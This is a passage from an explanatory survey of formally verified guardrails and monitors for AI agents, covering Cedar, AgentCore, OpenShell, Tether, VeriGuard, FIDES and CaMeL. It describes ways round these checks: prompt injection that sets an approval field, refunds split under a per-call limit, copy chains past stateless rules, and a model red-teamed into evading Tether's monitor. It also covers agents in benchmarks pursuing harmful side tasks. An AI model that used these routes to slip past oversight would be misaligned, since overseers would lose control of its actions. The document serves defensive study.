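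Writing the proofs uncovered 4 bugs, all in the validator, and testing uncovered 21 more in various components. One of those 21 was that the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the formal model didn't, which could matter for a rule that restricts access by address. Testing missed some bugs, including an error in the Rust code for the `in` operator, which decides whether a user belongs to a group. The refund rules depend on that operator. Another missed bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs, and the team found it while trying to prove that the validator always finishes. AWS fixed all of these bugs.

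Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but judged that the tools were not yet adequate. They therefore have a strong proof about a small model, and good but incomplete evidence that the running code matches it. Outsiders can re-check the proofs. Lean's *Test "cedar"*, a benchmark page for programs that check Lean proofs, shows that several different checkers accept the full Cedar development. This makes an error in the proofs unlikely, but it is not evidence about the Rust code.

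### Solver checks in products for agents

When Amazon announced Policy in AgentCore in December 2025, its example was a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that AgentCore builds a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the tools connected to the gateway. The solver's formulas therefore have variables for the caller, the tool and its arguments, but none for what the tool does after it receives the call.

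The solver looks for general faults, such as rules that can never apply. A refund rule for customers who are both Gold and Platinum is one example, where the author meant "or". The solver also finds rules that always apply, such as a discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, and rules that conflict, such as one that permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another that forbids all their refunds below $500. These checks catch errors that people miss, but the shop's original rule 2 would probably pass, since it can apply, applies only to supervisors and conflicts with no other rule. To find the $1,001 refund, the shop has to write its boundary as a second policy, which AWS's open-source analysis tool can compare with the first.

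When someone edits the rules, the tool can produce a table that marks the new rules for each of the agent's tools as equivalent or more permissive. In AWS's example, a rule blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor adds the condition that the order must exceed 200 units. The added condition narrows the block, so an order of 73 units now gets the discount, even though the edit looks stricter. The table correctly marks the discount rules as more permissive, but the 73-unit order appears only in AWS's explanation. Including this counterexample would make the table much more useful, because a reviewer with just the table would have to work out what had changed.

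AWS also writes that an attempt to attach a faulty set of rules to a gateway fails and returns a description of the problem. According to *Policy create and update* in AWS's product documentation, this depends on a setting. In strict mode, AgentCore rejects a new rule if the solver finds a fault in it or in its combination with existing rules. If the developer chooses to ignore findings, AgentCore checks the rule only against the schema. An auditor should ask which setting was on when each rule was added. All of these descriptions come from AWS, but the analysis tool is public, so a customer can re-run the comparisons.

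OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox and checks its outbound requests, as NVIDIA's *OpenShell* explains. NVIDIA says that OpenShell evaluates each action by the program making it, the destination, the method and the path, so a policy can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. OpenShell's policy prover uses a solver to check whether the permissions a policy grants, including those that come with connected services, stay within boundaries the operator has set. It either proves that they do or returns a specific action that exceeds them.

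This would help the shop whose script contacts the payment service directly, bypassing its refund gate. The operator could set a boundary that only the refund tool may write to the payment service, and the prover would look for a permitted route that breaks it. The code change that added the prover to OpenShell lists the problems it searches for, including ways to send data out, ways around a ban on writing, and chains of programs that together gain more access than intended. The result depends on the prover's description of each program, because the solver would miss a route created by a program's undocumented ability to send data. The prover was added with seven passing tests written by its developers, which is little evidence for a security tool. NVIDIA describes the prover's results as input for human and AI reviewers of policy changes. An OpenShell agent that hits a restriction can propose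 a change to its own policy, and a person gives the final approval, so showing that person a concrete action the change would allow could prevent a serious mistake.

In August 2026, Google's *Securing the agentic era* introduced a solver for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which developers use to write policy conditions. Google is concerned that agents now write and rewrite policies and may produce rules that pass the existing tests but fail on other inputs. The solver can check whether two expressions are equivalent, whether an expression is always true, or whether a policy respects an invariant. An invariant consists of assumptions and a conclusion that must follow from them.

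Google's example of an invariant closely resembles the refund problem. A policy decides which programs may run on a company's servers. Under the invariant, the policy must refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. But the policy's first rule admits any program that asks for special privileges on the live servers. The solver returns such a request as a counterexample, with the approval set to false and an empty list of groups. An engineer can identify the faulty rule from that output.

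CEL is less restricted than Cedar, and developers can add their own functions that the solver can't interpret. If a possible violation depends on such a function, the tool reports "Inconclusive", so according to Google, every violation it does report is real. The tool also examines nested data only to a depth the developer sets, so a "Verified" result on such data presumably holds only to that depth. These are Google's claims about its own tool, but anyone can download it and test them.

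AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, combines several of these ideas. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that the service denies access to tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs. The solver flags rules that conflict and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, reviewers can see which scenarios and which recorded calls it would block. Most reviewers will probably find this easier to judge than a logical comparison. However, past calls show little about a new attack, and a list of blocked calls won't reveal a rule that permits too much. AWS deploys the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to an open-source sandbox called Strands Box. The customers AWS names, including Delta Air Lines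 and the mortgage auditor LoanLogics, are mostly still planning to use the service, so for now the evidence for it comes from AWS itself.

### What "never" covers

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the strongest claim for these products when he launched Greenlight. ITWeb reports that he said the logic rules out misinterpretation and leaves an agent no way to "break a specified rule". He also argued that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step succeeds only about 35% of the time over 1,000 steps. The figure is closer to 37%, but he is right that small errors add up. This is an odd argument for a gate, though, because blocking a wrong call doesn't complete the task, and a wrong call that breaks no rule, such as a $400 refund to the wrong customer, still goes through.

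Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, was more careful. According to UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, which relays a report in Fortune, he claimed that the service can verify all possible combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model. Limiting the claim to a specified model makes it defensible, but much of what the shop cares about is outside that model.

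For example, the solver proved that the repaired refund rules allow no refund above $1,000 without approval, where "approval" means that the field `context.input.approved` is true. The LLM fills in that field as an argument of the tool call. If the sofa customer convinces the agent that a manager agreed, the agent can set the field to true and the gate will allow the $2,000 refund. The proof is still correct, because the formula defines approval only as that field being true. AWS's account of AgentCore distinguishes a customer's tier, which can come from a signed login token that the model can't alter, from an order quantity, which comes from the model. The shop should likewise take approvals from a system that supervisors control, and each approval should name the order and the amount, or the agent could use one approval for many refunds.

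The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the gate allows a call. The refund tool might add shipping costs to the amount, or treat 1,000 as pounds instead of dollars. Nor does the proof show that the gateway is enforcing the rules. AWS provides a mode, useful for testing new rules, that records each decision without blocking the call. If a shop forgot to switch it off, its payment service would be unprotected even though its rules had been proved.

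The solver only compares one formal text with another, so it can't check whether the rule means what the shop intended. If the same employee writes the rules and the boundary, and misunderstands the refund policy, the solver will confirm that they match. Even a simple word can be hard to define. AWS needed an exact definition of "public" for its one-click setting that blocks public access to stored files. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that a policy should mention only a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users, and that AWS counts it as public if it grants access to anyone else. Internet addresses complicated this, because treating each address as a separate trusted party could make a policy look public. People had to make these choices before the solver could prove anything about "public", and someone at the shop has to make similar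 ones about "approval" and "refund".

"Never" is therefore accurate only for the claim that a correctly enforced gate will not allow a refund call with an amount above 1,000 and no approval in the request. That guarantee is useful, but the split refunds still pass because the formula has a variable for the amount of one refund but not for the total. The shop could add that variable if a program supplied the running total with each request, but the proof would then depend on that program keeping the total correctly.

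## Proving properties of the monitor that applies the rules

A monitor that keeps a running total can stop the split refunds, and the shop can prove that it does so in runs of any length. Ignoring approvals, let `t` be the total refunded so far on the sofa order, starting at 0. When the agent requests a refund of `a` dollars, the monitor allows it if `t + a ≤ 1000` and then replaces `t` with `t + a`. Otherwise, it refuses and leaves `t` unchanged. The shop wants to prove that `t` never exceeds 1,000. This is true at the start, and if it is true before a request, it is also true afterwards, because a refusal leaves `t` unchanged and an allowed refund brings it to at most 1,000. It is therefore true after any number of requests.

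This is a proof by induction. A statement that stays true throughout a run is an invariant of the monitor. The solver's proof about the refund rules covered only single requests, so it could not establish an invariant.

The total is easy to track because every refund call contains its amount. Confidential data is harder to follow. Suppose the shop also runs a coding agent that can use a command line. The agent copies the customer list into a temporary file, copies that file into a status report, and uploads the report to a website where it often posts reports. No single command looks harmful. To judge the upload, the monitor needs a record of what the report contains, and the upload command doesn't include that information.

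### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as data moves. The idea dates from the 1970s, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes its recent use in agents to decide which tool calls to allow. The simplest scheme has two labels, Public and Sensitive, with Public ⊑ Sensitive, where ⊑ means "is no stricter than". When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join, written ⊔. This is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both:

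- `x ⊑ x ⊔ y` and `y ⊑ x ⊔ y`
- if `x ⊑ z` and `y ⊑ z`, then `x ⊔ y ⊑ z`

So Public ⊔ Sensitive is Sensitive, and a report that includes one sensitive line becomes sensitive as a whole.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy, with Trusted ⊑ Untrusted, so a message that mixes the shop's own text with a customer's email is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a finer scheme for confidentiality, in which a label is the set of people who may read the data and the join of two labels is their intersection. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a document made from both.

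A confidentiality rule permits a message only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read its contents. An integrity rule permits a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence it. The confidentiality rule alone doesn't stop an attacker from planting instructions in a web page or an email (a prompt injection), but it limits where the agent can send data if the attack works.

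### How Tether follows a shell command

Labels need accurate information about where data goes, which is hard to get from the text of a shell command. A one-line command can start a script that opens hundreds of files, and running the command to see what it does may cause harm. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a system from Google DeepMind and others, solves this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system while a local proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether records the command's system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, write data or connect to other machines.

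A component called Isolate translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action. The agent can read a file or receive network data, which brings the content into its context. It can write, create or delete a file, and it can copy, join or download files without reading their content. It can also send something from its context over the network, upload a file, or raise its privileges on the machine. A monitor written in Lean then checks each action against the policy. Tether forwards a held network request if the monitor has allowed every action so far, and discards a command's file changes if the monitor denies any of the command's actions.

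The monitor keeps a label for the agent's context, the agent's privilege level, and labels for every file and network address. In slightly simplified form, with `T` as the context's label and `σ(f)` as the label of file `f`, some of its updates are:

```
read f:         T    becomes  T ⊔ σ(f)
write f:        σ(f) becomes  σ(f) ⊔ T
copy f to g:    σ(g) becomes  σ(f)
```

Reading a sensitive file makes the agent's context sensitive, along with everything the agent writes afterwards. Copying the file doesn't, because the agent never receives its content. An agent can therefore copy a sensitive file and still post harmless messages.

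In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent may read a company's server inventory for local checks and post status reports to GitHub, but it must not send the inventory there. The inventory starts with the label Sensitive and the report with Public. The rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

| Step | What the command does | Report's label before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads the report | Public | Allow |
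| 2 | Copies the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and the report becomes Sensitive |
| 3 | Uploads the report | Sensitive | Deny |

Steps 1 and 3 run the same command. A control that receives only the command's text, as a stateless Cedar rule would, must give the same verdict both times, so one verdict will be wrong. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report, the label carries over to each copy, and the same rule still denies the upload. The agent can still upload a different report that it copied from a public template.

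Memory alone would not be enough for this. Sistla and colleagues wrote the same policy in Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar for rules about earlier events. One Dogwood rule catches a single copy, catching two takes a second rule, and a long enough chain of copies evades any fixed set of rules. By default, the rules also cover only the last 24 hours. A broader rule could block every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block the public template. Dogwood's log holds most of the necessary information, but its language can't express "any number of copies". A label summarizes the whole history at each step, so the rule doesn't have to search that history. Sistla and colleagues are comparing their work with a competitor's, but they print the Dogwood rules, so anyone can check them.

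If a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate has to assume that the second contains data from the first, even when it doesn't. This avoids missing real data flows but causes some false alarms.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Cedar's proofs are about a Lean model, and random tests check that the separate production code matches it. Tether's prototype runs the Lean definition itself, so the proofs apply to the program that makes the decisions. This makes the prototype slower, and Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster deployment could use Cedar's approach.

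| Part of the system | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Adding permissive rules to a policy never overrides one of its denials | Lean proof |
| No rule or default can skip a policy that another policy requires | Lean proof |
| The order of the rules makes no difference | Lean proof |
| A denied action leaves all labels and privileges unchanged | Lean proof |
| Seven invariants of the policy used in the experiments | Lean proof |
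| Isolate's translation of system calls into abstract actions | Random tests and attack exercises |
| Operating-system kernel, tracing, disposable file system, network proxy | Trusted |
| Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Trusted |

The first four properties hold for any policy and any set of labels. They are useful mostly because they let people combine policies safely. For example, a developer who adds a permissive rule for one project can't accidentally weaken a policy that the security team requires.

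The invariants give more information about what the agent can do. A user describes a bad state, and Lean must accept a proof that no sequence of allowed actions reaches it. One invariant of the experimental policy is that secret data never enters the agent's context. The policy has four confidentiality labels, in the order Public, Internal, Sensitive, Secret. Two of its rules deny reading any file labeled Secret and receiving data from any network source with that label.

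Part of the proof shows that if `T ⊑ Sensitive` at the start, `T` never reaches Secret. Only reading a file and receiving network data can change `T`, and they change it to `T ⊔ s`, where `s` is the label of the source. The monitor allows these actions only if `s ⊑ Sensitive`, so `T ⊔ s ⊑ Sensitive` by the second property of the join above. The other nine actions don't change `T`, and a denied action changes nothing. So `T ⊑ Sensitive` still holds after every action, however long the run.

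This shows only that the label stays low. If an update rule failed to pass a label on, secret data could enter the context under a Public label. The Lean theorem therefore also defines the flow of data separately from the labels and proves that nothing labelled Secret at the start reaches the context. Other invariants ensure, for example, that secret data can reach only local hosts and that an agent that has read untrusted data can't raise its privileges.

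A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean's checker rejects wrong ones. If the invariant is false, the model can instead propose a sequence of actions that breaks it, which Lean also checks. If the model finds neither, the user gets no answer. A person still has to check what the invariant means, as with the solver's boundary, and the policy's exemptions can weaken it. For instance, the proof that system files stay unchanged excludes the paths that a task is allowed to edit.

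The proof also doesn't cover the starting labels. The experimental policy treats any file that no labelling rule mentions as Public and Trusted. If the shop forgets to label its customer list, Tether will let the agent upload it, even though every theorem still holds.

### Testing the translation

The proofs are about abstract actions, so they depend on Isolate reporting the right ones. Sistla and colleagues tested this by generating random sequences of file operations. For each sequence, they computed the correct abstract actions directly, then turned the sequence into a real shell script that used randomly chosen commands and ran it through Isolate. The monitor should produce the same verdict and labels both ways. Like the similar testing behind Cedar, this can find only errors that the generator can trigger.

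The researchers also told a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past the monitor in a small fake environment, with ten tasks of up to 15 rounds each. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as they fixed the gaps it found, such as a way of linking files that Isolate had missed. The initial 40% is more informative than the final 0%. The Lean proofs would have been just as valid for that first version, because all the gaps were in the translation. The 0% shows that one attacker stopped finding ways past the monitor, which Anderson already considered weak evidence in 1972.

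Tether's tracing has some gaps by design. It can't follow certain ways of moving data, so Tether blocks them. Tether can read the contents of encrypted web traffic only for the simulated services in the experiments, but it records the destination of every request.

### Tether on recorded runs

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which an agent did ordinary software work, sometimes along with a harmful side task. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena has more than 340 tasks in 10 simulated production environments, with 81 harmful side tasks.

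| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not requested and 7 involved contact with an undeclared host. A company might well want to stop both. In the other 17, the agent opened sensitive or secret files, often because a search command opens every file in a folder. Tether can't detect whether the agent used what the search opened.

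The researchers tested Auto Mode, the judge model that reviews commands in Claude Code, on the same recordings, using Claude Sonnet 5. In its default setting, it caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and blocked 3.5% of the harmless ones, fewer than Tether did. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, where tracing should help most.

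The perfect score applies only to runs that Sistla and colleagues call in scope, in which every command ran in the foreground, Isolate could capture it, and Tether had a model of what the command did. This excludes database queries, background processes, and harm that depends on what a file's contents mean. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit performs the same abstract action as one that writes good code there.

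The researchers count 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs as needing a judgment about their content, which no formal monitor can make. A stricter policy that forbids all background processes and database access would intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. But it would block harmless queries along with harmful ones, and the researchers give no false-alarm rate for it. Tether's full analysis therefore applies to a fairly small part of LinuxArena.

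The in-scope figures are probably slightly inflated too. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy with a language model, testing each draft on benchmark runs and revising it until it no longer blocked too much. They set each task's labels from its description, without using the side tasks, but they had already adjusted the shared rules to fit benchmark runs. A fair test would use a benchmark that was not used to write the policy.

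Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack at its overall rate of 4.7%. The researchers raise the same problem and suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases instead of denying the action.

### VeriGuard and proofs about policy code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves properties of a policy's code before the agent runs. A language model turns an English request into a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason, and writes formal conditions the function must meet. The user clarifies anything ambiguous, or a model chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. VeriGuard runs automatically generated tests on the code, then passes it to Nagini, a program verifier for Python.

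Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form `{pre} p {post}`, which means that if `pre` is true before program `p` runs, `post` is true when it finishes. For the shop, `post` could be that the function denies every unapproved request with an amount above 1,000. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises the code or the conditions.

While the agent runs, the verified function makes each decision, but a language model supplies its arguments, such as the refund amount and whether anyone approved the refund, by reading the agent's inputs and outputs. As with the approval field in the Cedar rule, the proof covers only what happens after the arguments arrive, so the trusted base includes a language model that reads the attacker's text. The function also doesn't remember earlier calls. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the model that writes the formal conditions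 can make mistakes, and that users have to check those conditions.

On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on simulated agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0% with all four models tested. The formal proof doesn't explain this result, because a judge model that received the same information and decided whether each action broke the policy also reached 0%. In the paper's tests of VeriGuard's components, attack success had already reached 0% before the verification step was added.

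VeriGuard did better at letting the agent finish its work. Under attack, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard, 40.2% with the judge model and 42.1% with no defence. Much of this depends on what happens after a refusal. Ending the whole task stopped every attack but left no task complete. Warning the agent and letting it make a new plan kept completion at 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Warning the agent and also blocking the specific tool call gave the best results.

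### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A simple agent with integrity labels soon becomes useless, because once it reads a customer's email, its whole context is untrusted and the monitor must refuse every payment it proposes. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, and CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the actions.

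In FIDES, when a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, the planning model receives only the name of a variable that holds the data. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to her manager. The planning model requests the emails and receives a variable. It then asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the variable's content. The summary is stored in another variable, which the planning model sends to the manager. An instruction hidden in an email can distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add a second message, because the planning model never reads the instruction.

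In some tasks, the planner must learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no and record that limit in the label. A policy can then accept the answer because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit, though the attacker could still make the answer wrong. The version that Costa and colleagues evaluated did not include this feature.

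They prove that their labelled planning loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. If this property holds, repeating the exact steps of a run with different secret data produces the same public results. The definition fixes the steps, so it does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential file lists a shortage, the email reveals the shortage whatever it contains. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads anything secret. The proof covers only the algorithm, so the code, the labels, the policies and the user's own messages must still be trusted.

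Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. The benchmark's scoring counted a few successes, but the researchers inspected these and judged that they were not real. The checks therefore stop the attacks, and FIDES's more elaborate design mainly recovers some of the tasks lost to the checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

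| Task suite | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four suites, the checks cut completion from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made better use of the variables and doubled FIDES's advantage over the simple agent. Current models would presumably do better still. But some of the loss is inherent, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which an integrity rule forbids.

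The zero result is also partly due to the labels. AgentDojo doesn't provide any, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data even more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, also written in Python, on the call's arguments and their tags. If a planted instruction changes the address that the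 quarantined model extracts from an email, the tag still shows that the address came from the email, and the policy can block a payment to it.

Nobody has formally verified CaMeL, which its designers list as a limitation. Its protection comes from its design, so it depends on the interpreter, policies and tags being correct. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the cost comparatively modest. In Nikolaou and colleagues' own test, however, CaMeL using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, completed only 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks present. At least 22 of the failures came from plans that didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planner might fix. The test didn't include an unprotected agent, so it can't show how much of the shortfall CaMeL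 caused.

A plan that is complete before anything runs can also be checked in advance. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. It can therefore check obligations, which a monitor following one run can't enforce. If a plan opens a security ticket and one branch never resolves or escalates it, the checker returns that branch as a counterexample, and the planner can repair the plan before any tool runs. The guarantee presumably lapses if a tool fails halfway through. The researchers could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies, because the others depend on facts that become available during the run.

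The researchers also wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, plus an unsafe plan for each, and CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. One of the seven rules is supposed to require human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Its formula requires only that the plan has called the tool that requests approval, so a plan that disconnects the computer after a refusal would satisfy it.

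## How accurately written policies become formal rules

The formula for CaMeLoT's approval rule didn't match what the researchers meant, so the rule was wrong before the model checker ran. This mistake is easy to make, since most rules begin as sentences that a person, or increasingly a language model, has to turn into a formula.

### Parsing and meaning

A formula parses if it follows the grammar of its formal language, which a program can check immediately. It is semantically correct if it gives the intended verdict in every case. A program cannot verify this from the written policy alone, because the policy's wording has no exact meaning to compare the formula with.

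Suppose a model translates the shop's rule, "A refund above $1,000 needs a supervisor's approval", into a condition for permitting a refund. Let `a` be the amount, and let `v` be true when the request includes an approval.

| Condition for permitting | Parses? | Difference from the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| `(a ≤ 1000) ∨` | No | Nothing follows the "or" |
| `(a ≤ 1000) ∧ v` | Yes | Refuses every large refund, and small ones without approval |
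| `(a < 1000) ∨ v` | Yes | Refuses an unapproved refund of exactly $1,000 |
| `(a ≤ 1000) ∨ v` | Yes | None, if the limit applies to each refund separately |

The shop would notice on the first day that the second formula was wrong, because the gate would start blocking ordinary refunds, but it might not notice the error in the third for months.

The fourth is correct only if the limit applies to each refund, but the sentence could also mean a limit on each order. A formula that adds up the refunds on an order would be an equally fair translation, and it would stop the sofa customer from collecting her money in three parts. Someone who knows what the shop wants has to choose between the two readings.

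### Accuracy on planning problems

Measuring semantic correctness requires a correct formula for each sentence and a way to tell when two formulas mean the same thing. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides both for PDDL, a standard language for describing tasks to planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A PDDL task consists of a domain file, which defines the possible actions and their effects, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In the benchmark, a model writes the problem file from the domain file and an English description.

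Zuo and colleagues used templates to generate 145,918 pairs, each with a task description and a correct problem file. The tasks are stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarize, as in "all blocks are in a single tower". Many different files can describe the same task, so instead of comparing text, the researchers' program turns each of the two files being compared into a graph of objects and facts, and adds the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then looks for a way to match the objects that makes the two graphs identical.

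Given no examples, GPT-4o wrote files that parsed 96.1% of the time and that a planner could solve 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% described the right task. The highest share of files that described the right task was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B, an open model fine-tuned on data like the benchmark's.

Part of this was a formatting problem. The models often assigned types to objects although the domain file had none, and the scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error. GPT-4o therefore probably understood more than 24.8% of the descriptions. In their systematic review, Dantas and colleagues conclude from the same figures that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents.

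Newer models do far better on this benchmark. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 60 Planetarium problems. Each model could revise its file up to twice after automatic checks. The table shows the percentage of final files that were equivalent to the correct one.

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
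| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 |

The older figures no longer describe the best models. But a model that succeeds 60 times out of 60 could still have an error rate of up to about 5%, and the newer models may have seen Planetarium in training, because it has been public since 2024.

The descriptions are also unusually tidy. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. Every model translated more than 92% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the domain model couldn't represent. The researchers work for the company Filuta AI and tested only goals, but messy wording by itself doesn't seem to ruin the translation.

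Accuracy is harder to assess when rules involve numbers and time. Rosa and colleagues also tested planning problems with numerical quantities or durations, which are closer to a shop's rules about amounts and deadlines. Of GPT-5.5's files, 97–98% passed every automatic check but only 7–13% matched the reference. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 93–100% and 22–25%. True accuracy is probably higher than these match rates, because the researchers could compare only the files' structure, which is too strict a test. On Planetarium, 23% of Claude Opus 4.7's files failed the same comparison when it had no example, although all of them were equivalent in meaning. Some of the errors in the numerical and timed problems were real, such as leaving out the quantity to be minimized or some of the starting numbers.

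This evidence about safeguards is indirect. According to *PDDLCoder* (2026), Planetarium assumes a fixed domain, so the model never has to invent the vocabulary. By contrast, a company that formalizes its refund policy must first decide what counts as an approval and which field records it. A planning problem also describes one situation, while a policy rule has to be right in every situation. Someone may notice a wrong planning goal because the plan looks odd, but a wrong prohibition may go unnoticed until the case it mishandles comes up.

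AWS's Automated Reasoning checks perform a task closer to the shop's. They turn a policy document into formal rules and then test a chatbot's answers against them. AWS claims a verification accuracy of "up to 99%", and "up to" implies a best case. The result also depends on how accurately both the policy and each answer are translated into formal logic, so a company would need to measure the accuracy on its own documents.

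### How much of a policy has a formula

Some requirements can't be translated accurately because no suitable formula exists. Hong and colleagues judged 74% of the requirements in three policies enforceable by code. The share ranged from 34 of 57 for the medical assistant to 42 of 51 for the airline and 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant.

Whether code can enforce a requirement also depends on how the agent is designed. The airline agent is supposed to collect the customer's details before the trip details, but no simple check on a tool call can enforce this order. A developer could enforce it by splitting the job between two agents that run in sequence, but this is a much bigger change than adding a rule.

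Even when a formula exists, writing it can require expert knowledge. Of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, the researchers implemented 23 and found one already built into the benchmark. They left out the other ten because they lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the appropriate dosage units for different drugs. A language model might supply the units, but a qualified person would then have to check them.

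The researchers wrote the formal rules themselves, checked them against the benchmark data, and ran the agents with and without enforcement. The table shows violations of the rules they implemented.

| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, rules only in the prompt | Tasks completed, rules only in the prompt | Tasks completed, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
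| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcement didn't reduce completion in any of these settings. The improvements were statistically significant for the car and medical agents but not for the airline agents, whose suite has only 50 tasks. After reading the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result. The error message also names the rule, so the agent can try a permitted alternative. This depends on the gate returning a useful reason, and Cedar's default refusal, for example, doesn't include one.

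Violations fell to zero with enforcement on, but this is limited evidence that the formal rules match the written policy. The researchers counted violations using the same rules, run in a mode that records breaches without blocking them. If they had misread a sentence in the policy, the gate would have enforced the misreading and the count would still have been zero. The car benchmark provides a partly separate check because it has its own score for following the policy, which relies in part on a judge model. That score rose from 0.83 to 0.97, so the formal rules probably capture most of what the benchmark's designers meant.

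### Learning rules from corrected decisions

A company could also derive formal rules from examples of good and bad decisions instead of from a written policy. The system in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with no rules. After each batch of agent actions, it receives labels marking some of the actions as ones to allow or refuse, and a language model proposes changes to the rules.

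VEPA first uses another language model, the parser, to turn each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the sensitivity of the data and the recipient's affiliation. Each field takes its value from a fixed list. A rule combines conditions on these fields with a verdict, for example to refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external. When the rules give a wrong verdict, the model can propose to add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A separate program, the verifier, then rejects the proposal in two cases:

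- A rule uses a field, value or operator that doesn't exist.
- Two rules with opposite verdicts could both apply to some possible action.

In the second case, the program returns the conflicting rules, and the model can use them in its next attempt. VEPA tries up to 30 proposals per update.

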